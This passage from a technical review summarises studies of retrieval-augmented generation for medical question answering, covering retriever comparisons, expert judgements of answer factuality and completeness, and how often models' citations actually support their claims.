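| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.3 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 | 83.6 |

Adding retrieved passages lowered every model's exam accuracy by at least 2 points, even with its best retrieval method, and the choice of method made little difference. For most pairings of model and corpus, the methods differed by 1 to 2 points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues give that range for every pairing, but a few gaps are larger. With Llama 70B and Yahoo Answers, TF-IDF scored 85.8% and MedCPT 81.3%. With the same model and PubMed, MedCPT scored 86.5% and the hybrid 82.1%.

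When the corpus was PubMed, MedCPT beat BM25 with all five models, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. This is what we might expect from MedCPT's training on PubMed searches, but the evidence is modest. Each average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the five results aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions with the same passages. Neither method was consistently ahead on the other three corpora.

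The study may also put MedCPT at a slight disadvantage. It scales all of MedCPT's article vectors to the same length, but MedCPT was trained to compare vectors of unequal length. Nobody has reported how much this changes the ranking.

Some of the absolute scores are hard to explain. Llama 70B answered 91.7% of the MedQA questions correctly with passages from Yahoo Answers and 81.1% with passages from medical textbooks. The gap is about ten times the sampling error. It seems more likely to come from how the study extracted or scored answers than from the quality of Yahoo Answers. Llama 8B scored 83.8% on MedQA without passages, while Med42, a medical model of the same size, scored 55.5% on the same 1,273 questions in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026). It is therefore safer to compare these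 scores with others from the same study than with scores from other studies.

The other seven datasets ask for written answers, mostly to questions from the public. The main score, ROUGE-L, measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Every model averaged between 12 and 15 out of 100, and the four methods differed by no more than 0.4 points. The only sizeable gain was on 80 summary questions from BioASQ, where PubMed passages raised Llama 70B's score from 21.9 to 29.0. Because ROUGE-L measures matching words and not medical accuracy, it could easily miss a difference that expert reviewers would notice.

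*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* seems to contradict MIRAGE, but much of the disagreement comes from its choice of questions. Its ten main datasets leave out PubMedQA and include only 80 questions from BioASQ, so they contain few of the questions on which retrieval helped GPT-3.5 most in MIRAGE. The two studies are closer on exam questions, where retrieval in MIRAGE helped GPT-3.5 little and made GPT-4 less accurate.

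### Relevant passages, with and without distractors

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also ran two small tests on PubMedQA, this time with PubMed as the only corpus. They chose 100 questions for which a language model judged that the passages from each of the four methods contained enough information to answer. The models received those passages in the first test, and the same passages mixed with 20 unrelated documents in the second. The table gives the share of correct answers.

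| Model | No passages | BM25 | TF-IDF | MedCPT | Hybrid | BM25 + 20 unrelated | MedCPT + 20 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

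Relevant passages greatly helped the two Llama models but did not help the two Qwen models, so the model's ability to use evidence mattered more than the search method. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 0.41 without passages, 0.42 with passages retrieved by MedCPT and 0.50 with those retrieved by BM25.

With 100 questions, the standard error of a single score is about 0.05. Llama 70B scored 0.66 with BM25 and 0.54 with MedCPT. If the two results are independent, that gap is 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could account for it. The gain from 0.41 with no passages to 0.66 with BM25 is 3.7 times its standard error and almost certainly real.

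BM25's advantage, if real, may come from how PubMedQA was made. The dataset's questions are nearly identical to the titles of their source abstracts, and this study's index counts title words twice, so BM25 should find the source abstract very often. MedCPT may more often return a different study of the same question. The judge could accept that study as sufficient even if it reaches another conclusion, and the answer would then be marked wrong because the label comes from the source. The MIRAGE result partly supports this explanation. In MIRAGE, GPT-3.5 received 32 passages instead of five, enough to include a source abstract even if MedCPT ranked it tenth, and the two retrievers were level on PubMedQA.

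Adding 20 unrelated documents brought all 20 combinations of model and method below the score without passages. Llama 70B's score fell from 0.66 to 0.26 with BM25, which is worse than guessing. MedCPT now averaged 0.31 against 0.29 for BM25, a difference far too small to interpret.

That collapse may not occur in ordinary systems. GPT-3.5 scored 67.4% on PubMedQA in MIRAGE with 32 passages per question, even though most of those passages cannot have been the question's source. But the passages were on related subjects, and the two studies used different prompts and models. Random documents are also an unusual kind of noise, since a working retriever mostly returns documents that are close to the topic but don't answer the question.

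Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' weak use of evidence. They acknowledge that they didn't measure evidence use directly, and a model can answer correctly from memory. They also didn't test a reranker, a method that adapts the number of passages to the question, or any of the strongest commercial models. Their results therefore apply to small and medium-sized open models that receive a fixed number of unfiltered passages.

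### The number and position of passages

The number of passages the model receives affects how much a retriever's ranking can matter. In MIRAGE, accuracy on the exam datasets rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of passages, up to 32. Beyond that, adding passages began to lower accuracy. With eight passages or fewer, GPT-3.5 did worse on exams than with none. Accuracy on BioASQ jumped with the first passage and kept rising, while accuracy on PubMedQA was highest with very few.

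*MRAG* found the same contrast with GPT-3.5. Accuracy on MedQA rose as passages were added, up to 32, while accuracy on PubMedQA was highest with one or two. Each PubMedQA question has one source abstract, which the search usually finds among its first results, so additional passages mostly distract the model. A MedQA exam question may need several facts from different places.

This might partly explain why retrieval hurt the exam scores of the open models, which received only five passages. But when Nourbakhsh and colleagues varied the number of passages (k) from 1 to 50 with BM25 on a subset of the questions, Qwen 7B and Llama 70B did best with 25 or more, Llama 8B peaked at five, and Mistral declined after three. Scores on written answers hardly changed beyond five passages. The best k has to be found for each model and type of question, and a comparison of retrievers at one k may not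 hold at another.

Xiong and colleagues also grouped the PubMedQA and BioASQ questions by where the source passage appeared in the prompt. GPT-3.5 was most accurate when the source came early, less accurate when it was in the middle, and more accurate again when it was near the end. This pattern, known as "lost in the middle", is a reason to put the highest-ranked passages at the start or end of the prompt.

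The evidence on position is indirect because the retriever chose the positions. A source tends to rank low when the question is vague or oddly worded, which may also make the question harder to answer. Trappolini and colleagues provide better evidence because they moved the relevant passage deliberately. Their results suggest that the effect of position may be small in ordinary use.

### Newer general-purpose retrievers

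The only general-purpose dense retriever that MIRAGE compared with MedCPT was a 2021 version of Contriever, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues included none. Three other studies partly fill this gap. *MRAG* tested BGE-base and E5-Mistral. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the large BGE and E5 models. Martínez Rivera and Menolascina included DPR, an older dense retriever for general questions.

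The table shows average accuracy in per cent for each study. The averages cover different questions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Answering model | Passages | BM25 | MedCPT | General-purpose retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 32 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 68.6 (Contriever) |
| *MRAG* | GPT-3.5 | 8 | 51.5 | 56.0 | 57.1 (BGE-base) |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 5 | 48.3 | 38.2 | 45.8 (E5-large) |
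| Martínez Rivera and Menolascina | Llama 8B | 5 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 (DPR) |

The *MRAG* average covers PubMedQA, MedQA and a task on identifying how a drug relates to a disease. BGE-base beat MedCPT on all three, by 0.8, 1.5 and 1.0 points, and the much larger E5-Mistral did no better than BGE-base. Fusing BGE-base with MedCPT added at most 0.2 points on any task. Each of these gaps is close to the sampling error, so the results show that the general-purpose BGE-base was at least as good as the biomedical MedCPT, but not that it was better. Replacing the medical corpus with a general one lowered PubMedQA accuracy by 11 points.

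BM25's weak result in *MRAG* conflicts with its tie in MIRAGE. A possible reason is that GPT-3.5 received eight passages in *MRAG* instead of 32, which gives a good ranking more influence. The *MRAG* figures also call for some caution, because four of the five accuracies with retrieval for the medical model PMC-LLaMA equal those in the MedRAG paper after rounding, although the retriever and the number of passages were different. Those rows may not be independent measurements.

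Kim and colleagues tested retrievers on MedQA, BioASQ and MMLU-Med, searching about 5.8 million passages from MedCorp. MedCPT did worst by far, trailing BM25 by 21 points on MMLU-Med. But their baseline scores are suspiciously low. Llama 3 answered only 42% to 47% of the BioASQ questions correctly, while random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right. Some of the wrong answers may have been replies in the wrong format, but the paper reports no score without passages that would help check this.

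The study's main experiment changed the query instead of the retriever. Qwen2.5 72B wrote two short texts, one about the probable answer and one about the most tempting wrong answer. Each passage's score was its similarity to the first text minus its similarity to the second. In one question, Llama 3 had to identify the antiviral drug that eased a man's Parkinson's symptoms. Searching with the first text alone returned reports of drugs that cause such symptoms, and Llama 3 chose ribavirin. Subtracting similarity to the second text brought up passages on amantadine, the correct answer.

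Rewriting the query raised average accuracy from 38.2% to 55.0% with MedCPT and from 48.3% to 58.9% with BM25, so the gap shrank from 10.0 points to 3.9. Part of the gain may have come from Qwen's own knowledge. Qwen is about nine times the size of the model that answered, and it was given the answer options, which MIRAGE withholds from the search, so the passages could reflect its guess. Still, MedCPT gained the most from the rewriting, as expected of a retriever that performs poorly on long questions.

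Martínez Rivera and Menolascina present their system, a small encoder and a reranker fine-tuned on PubMedQA, as the best on MIRAGE. It averaged 44.48% against MedCPT's 44.36%, a difference of about a sixth of the standard error of either average. MedCPT scored higher on BioASQ (53.4% to 48.1%) and lower on MedMCQA (39.6% to 41.7%). MedCPT also found the right passage more often in a direct test on PubMedQA, with a recall@10 of 96.7% against 93.8%.

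Their corpus made a fair test of retrieval almost impossible because it held only one million PubMed abstracts, about 4% of those in MedRAG, and so probably lacked the source abstracts for most PubMedQA questions. All the retrievers scored between 23.8% and 29.0% on PubMedQA, which is below chance. The system's main advantage is faster indexing, at 0.8 milliseconds per passage compared with 6.2 for MedCPT, but it takes about twice as long to answer a query.

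Sultana and colleagues searched medical textbooks for MedQA questions using the large versions of MedEmbed, a biomedical retriever, and BGE, a general-purpose model of the same size and architecture. In the four set-ups they highlight, where the language model first rewrote the question as a short search query, MedEmbed was ahead by an average of 0.10 points. But BGE was ahead in 13 of the 16 matched comparisons that can be made from the appendix, and by 1.1 points on average. These comparisons used dense search alone and covered two language models, with and without rewriting and reranking. The gap was widest, at 2.4 points, when the general model Gemma 3 answered without query rewriting.

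The same experiments show that a better retriever can add little for some models. When Med42 answered directly, the best dense set-up raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 60.5%, a statistically significant gain. When it reasoned step by step, it scored 59.7% without passages and 60.3% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.68). The choice of retriever mattered less than what the model could do with the passages, as with the rare cases in *When Cases Get Rare*, where BGE-large searched better than BM25 but gave only about two more correct answers per hundred.

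## From retrieved passages to factual and complete answers

A model can choose the right exam option from memory while citing an irrelevant passage, or receive the right passage and leave out a fact the patient needed. Measuring answer accuracy alone would miss both problems, so for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues evaluated each step separately. The Yale-led team recruited 18 medical students and junior doctors to judge what the retriever found, which passages the models cited and what the answers contained.

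### Two hundred queries and 1,924 essential facts

Half of the 200 queries were questions patients had asked doctors on an online platform, and half were patient cases for US licensing-exam practice. Each query had a list of must-have statements, the individual facts that an adequate answer needs. Doctors had already marked these for the patient questions. For the exam cases, GPT-4o picked them out of expert-written explanations. A medical student checked 293 of GPT-4o's decisions and agreed with 80.9% of them. The lists contain 1,924 facts, nearly ten per query.

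MedCPT searched MedRAG's four corpora and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, using the original question as the query. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered each query twice, once with the top 16 passages and once with none, for a total of 800 answers. The team based this simple design on a survey of 35 published medical RAG studies.

The experts made 80,482 judgements. They compared each query's 16 passages with every must-have statement for that query (30,784 judgements) and compared each cited reference with every passage to trace where it came from (26,032). They also checked 15,970 statements in the answers for accuracy and looked for each must-have statement in all four answers to its query (7,696). Despite the large total, the results rest on 200 queries and two models.

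A second annotator repeated some of the judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.757 for the relevance of passages and 0.742 for completeness, but only 0.512 for factuality, so the factuality scores are the least certain. Each annotator judged all four answers to a query without knowing which model wrote them or whether it had seen passages, so a strict annotator would have marked all four down alike.

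### What MedCPT found

A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partly.

| Among the top 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam cases | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Queries with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Retrieving more passages did not solve the problem. Coverage rose slowly with each extra passage, while the share of relevant passages fell.

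MedCPT's poor results on exam cases may reflect its training on short searches, but the cases may also be harder for any retriever. Explaining a case often depends on findings that separate one diagnosis from another, and the case may name neither diagnosis. The experts judged only MedCPT's results on these queries, so the figures don't show whether BM25 or a general-purpose retriever would have found more.

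### What the models cited

Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, compared with 43.0% for Llama. Citing passages at random would have given about 21.8%, so both models chose relevant passages more often than chance, but more than half of the passages they cited were irrelevant. For almost a third of the queries, none of the retrieved passages were relevant.

The models also often failed to cite relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of those it received and Llama cited 27.4%. The passages GPT-4o cited covered only 30.6% of the must-have statements and those Llama cited covered only 22.1%, compared with 40.7% for all the passages MedCPT retrieved.

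Of GPT-4o's references, 11.1% did not come from the search, compared with 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a sample of these and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. If the sample is typical, about a quarter of all of Llama's references may be invented.

### What the answers contained

Retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o answers with no factual errors from 68.0% (136 answers) to 62.0% (124 answers), and Llama's share from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of answers that fully included every must-have statement fell by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama.

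Counted by statement, factuality fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama, and completeness fell by 0.3 and 5.3 points, respectively. Answers contain about 20 statements on average, so even a small error rate per statement leaves many answers with at least one error. If errors fell at random across answers, 68% of answers would be free of errors when 98.1% of statements were correct, and a drop of half a point in statement factuality would lower that share to 62%. The actual drop for GPT-4o was 1.6 points, which suggests that many of the extra errors fell in answers that already had one.

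Each of these differences is uncertain on its own. If the answers with and without passages were independent samples, the standard error of GPT-4o's six-point fall would be about 4.8 points. A paired analysis would probably give a smaller error. All eight measures fell, which makes a benefit from this kind of retrieval unlikely, although the measures overlap, so they aren't eight separate tests.

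### How retrieval and citation relate to errors

Statements that cited a relevant passage were more often correct than those that cited an irrelevant one. The difference was small for GPT-4o (97.1% against 95.2%) and larger for Llama (94.0% against 85.3%).

To analyse completeness, the researchers sorted the must-have statements by whether MedCPT had retrieved a supporting passage and whether the model had cited it. They then compared the same model's answers with and without retrieved passages. The table gives completeness in per cent, with half credit for partly covered statements.

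| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, no passages | GPT-4o, with passages | Llama, no passages | Llama, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7 | 66.8 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 50.7 |
| Not retrieved | 58.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 39.4 |

Llama's coverage of facts that the search missed fell by 7.3 points, even though the model itself was unchanged. The retrieved passages seem to have shifted its answers towards their own content, so that it left out facts it would otherwise have included.

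These associations could have other causes. A hard question may lead to both a poor search and a wrong answer, which would link irrelevant citations to errors even if the passages did no harm. The completeness comparison partly avoids this problem because it compares each fact with the same model's answer without passages. But the grouping by citation is somewhat circular, since a model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a source for it. The "not retrieved" group is less affected by this because the search took place before the model wrote anything.

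Two of the study's cases show how a passage can mislead a model. GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen, but the study it cited had used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug and did not address which dose is safe. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, MedCPT returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama included some of that material in its answer.

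### Why a similar passage may not be sufficient evidence

The ibuprofen study mentions the drug and a dose, so a dense retriever will score it highly for a question about dosing, even if it contains nothing on safety.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a different standard, under which retrieved text is sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite, plausible answer. A single passage can be relevant, but sufficiency depends on the question and all the passages together. If a doctor asks whether a patient with kidney failure can take a certain drug, a trial showing that the drug works is relevant, but the model also needs evidence on its use in kidney failure.

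Joren and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them, using a language model that agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. When the text was insufficient, models often gave a wrong answer even though they could have declined. Adding passages made them decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without and 18.6% with. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

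Blocking every answer that lacks sufficient evidence would also block many correct ones. The larger models were still right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient text, through memory, lucky guesses or partial clues. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

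Sufficient text can also be wrong, since the definition requires only that it support a plausible answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which the correct answer had been replaced with a believable wrong one. Telling the models to abstain when the evidence was misleading did not solve the problem. An outdated guideline could mislead a model answering medical questions in the same way.

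Highly relevant articles can also contradict each other. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim, generated from one article, that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss during liver transplants better than aminocaproic acid. MedCPT retrieved a second article comparing the same two drugs, in which patients on aminocaproic acid lost the least blood. A model that received only one of these articles would have enough text to answer confidently. Settling the question requires judging the quality of the studies, which similarity scores do not measure.

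### How well relevance scores predict answers

The Yale-led team chose to judge passages by must-have statements partly because ordinary relevance labels predict answer quality poorly. They cite *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024), which measured the link with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. With BM25 as the retriever and human relevance labels, the correlation between nDCG and answer quality was 0.179 on one set of general questions, 0.142 on another and below 0.03 on two other tasks.

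Their alternative gives the language model one passage at a time and labels each passage by the quality of the resulting answer. On the same four tasks, the correlation rose to between 0.404 and 0.612. Some of the gain comes from using the same model to produce both the labels and the final answers.

The low correlations for human labels also have causes that may not apply to medicine. The labels applied to whole Wikipedia pages, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage from a labelled page as relevant, even if it lacked the answer. When they counted only passages that contained the answer, the correlation on the three question sets was 0.298 to 0.370. The answering model had only 60 million parameters and received 50 passages. On BioASQ, with larger models, Trappolini and colleagues found much stronger correlations, although their study design favoured this result.

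Later studies differ on whether retrieval scores predict answer quality. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) kept the question, the model and five BM25 passages fixed, and changed only which of the passages the model received and in what order. nDCG did not reliably predict answer quality, and the mismatch grew when the model could receive five passages instead of one. In *Beyond Relevance* (2026), retrieval scores that count the required facts in the passages reliably predicted output quality, though less so in systems with more complex or repeated searches.

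These scores count different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A score based on required facts, such as the coverage measure in the Yale-led study, is closer to a test of sufficiency. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) distinguishes how well a model does with passages from how much better it does with them than alone. Scores based on required facts miss this distinction, which matters because only the improvement is a reason to retrieve.

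### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried to improve the two weak stages, search and selection. For search, they had the model answer the question without passages, then used its reasoning and answer as the query. Like HyDE, this can supply the name of a disease that the question only describes.

To improve selection, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,200 of the experts' relevance labels to decide whether a passage contains supporting evidence. This filter goes through the top 256 passages and gives the answering model the highest-ranked ones it accepts, up to 32. If it accepts none, the model answers without passages. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.623 in cross-validation. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.442 on the same task without training on the labels.

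The researchers tested the filter and the rewritten query on 2,374 questions from five exam-style benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 53.9% without passages and 56.0% with ordinary retrieval. It rose to 57.8% with the filter alone, 58.7% with the rewritten query alone, and 60.5% with both.

Experts also repeated the step-by-step evaluation on cases from the JAMA Clinical Challenges, a series of published patient cases with multiple-choice questions. Across 27 cases, the repairs raised the share of relevant passages in the top eight from 41.7% to 53.7% and coverage of essential facts from 33.6% to 41.1%, but 36.3% of cited passages were still irrelevant. Factuality in 45 cases was 88.8% without passages, 87.4% with ordinary retrieval and 91.1% with the repairs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the repairs and ordinary retrieval runs from −1.0 to 8.5 points.

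Five cases had no relevant passage with ordinary retrieval, and six had none with the repairs. In one case about a child, the model first guessed a parvovirus infection, and the rewritten query led the search towards that disease. The search found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, the tick-borne infection ehrlichiosis. The R2MED results had raised the same worry.

### The shrinking benefit for stronger models

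Nine models answered the benchmark questions with and without retrieval. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, ordered by accuracy without retrieval. The last column compares the repaired system to answering without retrieval.

| Model | No passages | Ordinary retrieval | With both repairs | Gain from repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | +2.6 |
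| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | +3.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | +0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy for six of the nine models. The repairs beat ordinary retrieval for every model, but the two strongest were still less accurate than with no retrieval. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 3.9), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 1,278 JAMA cases, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with ordinary retrieval, and the repairs raised it to 84.4%.

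Having less room to improve could explain why a strong model gains less, but not why it would lose accuracy. The researchers suggest that strong models already know most of what the passages contain but can still be misled by irrelevant ones, which is consistent with GPT-4's losses on the MIRAGE exams. MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, gained about as little as general models of similar accuracy. Models that scored high without passages partly by chance could also appear to gain less, but the 29-point range between the weakest and strongest models is far too wide for chance to explain the pattern.

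The benchmarks probably understate what retrieval can do for a strong model. All five consist of exam-style questions, the kind on which MIRAGE also found little benefit, and none depends on a single recent study. A new guideline, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's record contains information that GPT-5.4 could not have learned in training. Kim, Sohn and colleagues say retrieval is most needed in these settings, but they did not test them.

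They did test one task based on private records, using 2,019 dermatology consultations at Yale's hospitals. Llama 3.1 8B ranked a documented diagnosis first in 44.2% of cases without passages, 52.4% with ordinary retrieval and 54.7% with the repaired system. The larger Llama 3.1 70B gained 5.3 points from the repaired system and almost nothing from ordinary retrieval. However, in a blinded review of 40 cases, the smaller model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six under all three conditions.

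### Replacing MedCPT

The team also replaced MedCPT with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a general-purpose retriever, in the repaired system. With either retriever, the two Llama models scored higher with passages than without them on all five types of medical query, and switching retrievers did not consistently improve results. The choice of corpus mattered more. Only the combined corpus helped both models on every type of query. Searching Wikipedia alone, or only textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines, lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases.

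This comparison gives little information about how the retrievers would differ in a simpler system, because both repairs probably narrow the gap between them. The query was the model's own reasoning, which includes diseases and drugs that the original question may not mention. The filter then examined 256 passages, so a good passage could reach the model whether the retriever ranked it tenth or hundredth. Experts judged the passages that Qwen3-Embedding found for 27 of the JAMA cases, but not those that MedCPT found for the same cases, and the comparison did not include BM25.

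Many JAMA cases and dermatology notes exceed MedCPT's input limit, so the researchers used the general-purpose model, Qwen3-Embedding, for both in their main tests. When they tried MedCPT on these cases, it received only the beginning of each long input.

### Whether cited sources support the claims

The Yale-led experts judged whether a cited passage contained essential facts, not whether it supported the sentence that cited it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested that support directly in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They found that 50% to 90% of models' answers to medical questions lacked full support from the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

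Restricting a search to PubMed doesn't guarantee better citations. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) had four models answer 500 BioASQ questions from PubMed abstracts and checked each citation with a model trained to detect whether one text implies another. The sources supported only a minority of the cited claims. The way a system attaches citations also matters. *MedCite* (2025), a system that retrieves and assigns citations for medical answers, improved citation recall by up to 47.39% and precision by up to 31.61% over earlier methods.

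In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer 222 questions about four heart and diabetes guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether the quotation was in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported every detail of the claim. On 70 sampled cases, the judge agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The table gives the percentage of claims that passed each test for five of the models.

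| Model | Has an accurate quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported once the judge searched the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

In most of the failures, the quotation supported only part of the advice. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant patient to take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. The missing support was usually in the sections the model had received (last column), so better retrieval would have fixed few of these failures for the stronger models. Instructing the models to quote support for every point improved most models' results.

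The conditions were favourable because Zhang and colleagues generated each question from a section of the guidelines, so they knew the guidelines contained the answer. They also replaced the usual retriever with a language model that chose sections from short summaries. The model found the right section more often than BM25 or OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small while returning fewer sections. This is feasible for four guidelines, but a model could not read summaries of 23.9 million abstracts for every question.

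Training can also change how faithfully a model cites. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians checked 300 cited claims and found that the evidence failed to support 29.9% of those from a model trained only on outcomes, compared with 5.2% from a model also rewarded for faithful citation. The sample included extra claims that an automatic judge had marked as unsupported, so the difference between the models is informative, but neither figure is an overall error rate.

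Newer models do not necessarily support their claims better. Jin, Fang and colleagues built a three-billion-parameter model, Med-V1, that checks a claim against an article about as accurately as GPT-5 does. They used it to check answers with citations from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and found that GPT-5 made more claims but had a similar rate of unsupported ones.

Doctors' preferences are a weaker test of citations. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 US physicians to compare answers from OpenEvidence, a commercial tool for clinicians, with those from three general-purpose models. On source quality, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points. But the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations, and pairs of physicians agreed on verifiability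 barely more than by chance. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company sent out the survey. The study also compared whole products, so it cannot show how much of the preference was due to retrieval.

Finding evidence against a claim is harder still. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues) describes a contest in which systems had to find PubMed articles that support a given sentence and others that contradict it. In the automatic scoring, the organisers' baseline scored an F1 of 44.3 out of 100 for supporting articles and 4.7 for contradicting ones. One of the better entries scored 67.2 and 14.2. A language model supplied the labels, so the figures are rough, and many sentences may have few contradicting articles to find.

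Statements retrieved from clinical guidelines still need checking. When Jin, Fang and colleagues ran Med-V1 on recent guidelines, it flagged statements that the cited articles did not appear to support. They reviewed 100 of these by hand and confirmed that a significant proportion were real errors, many of them about treatment effects.
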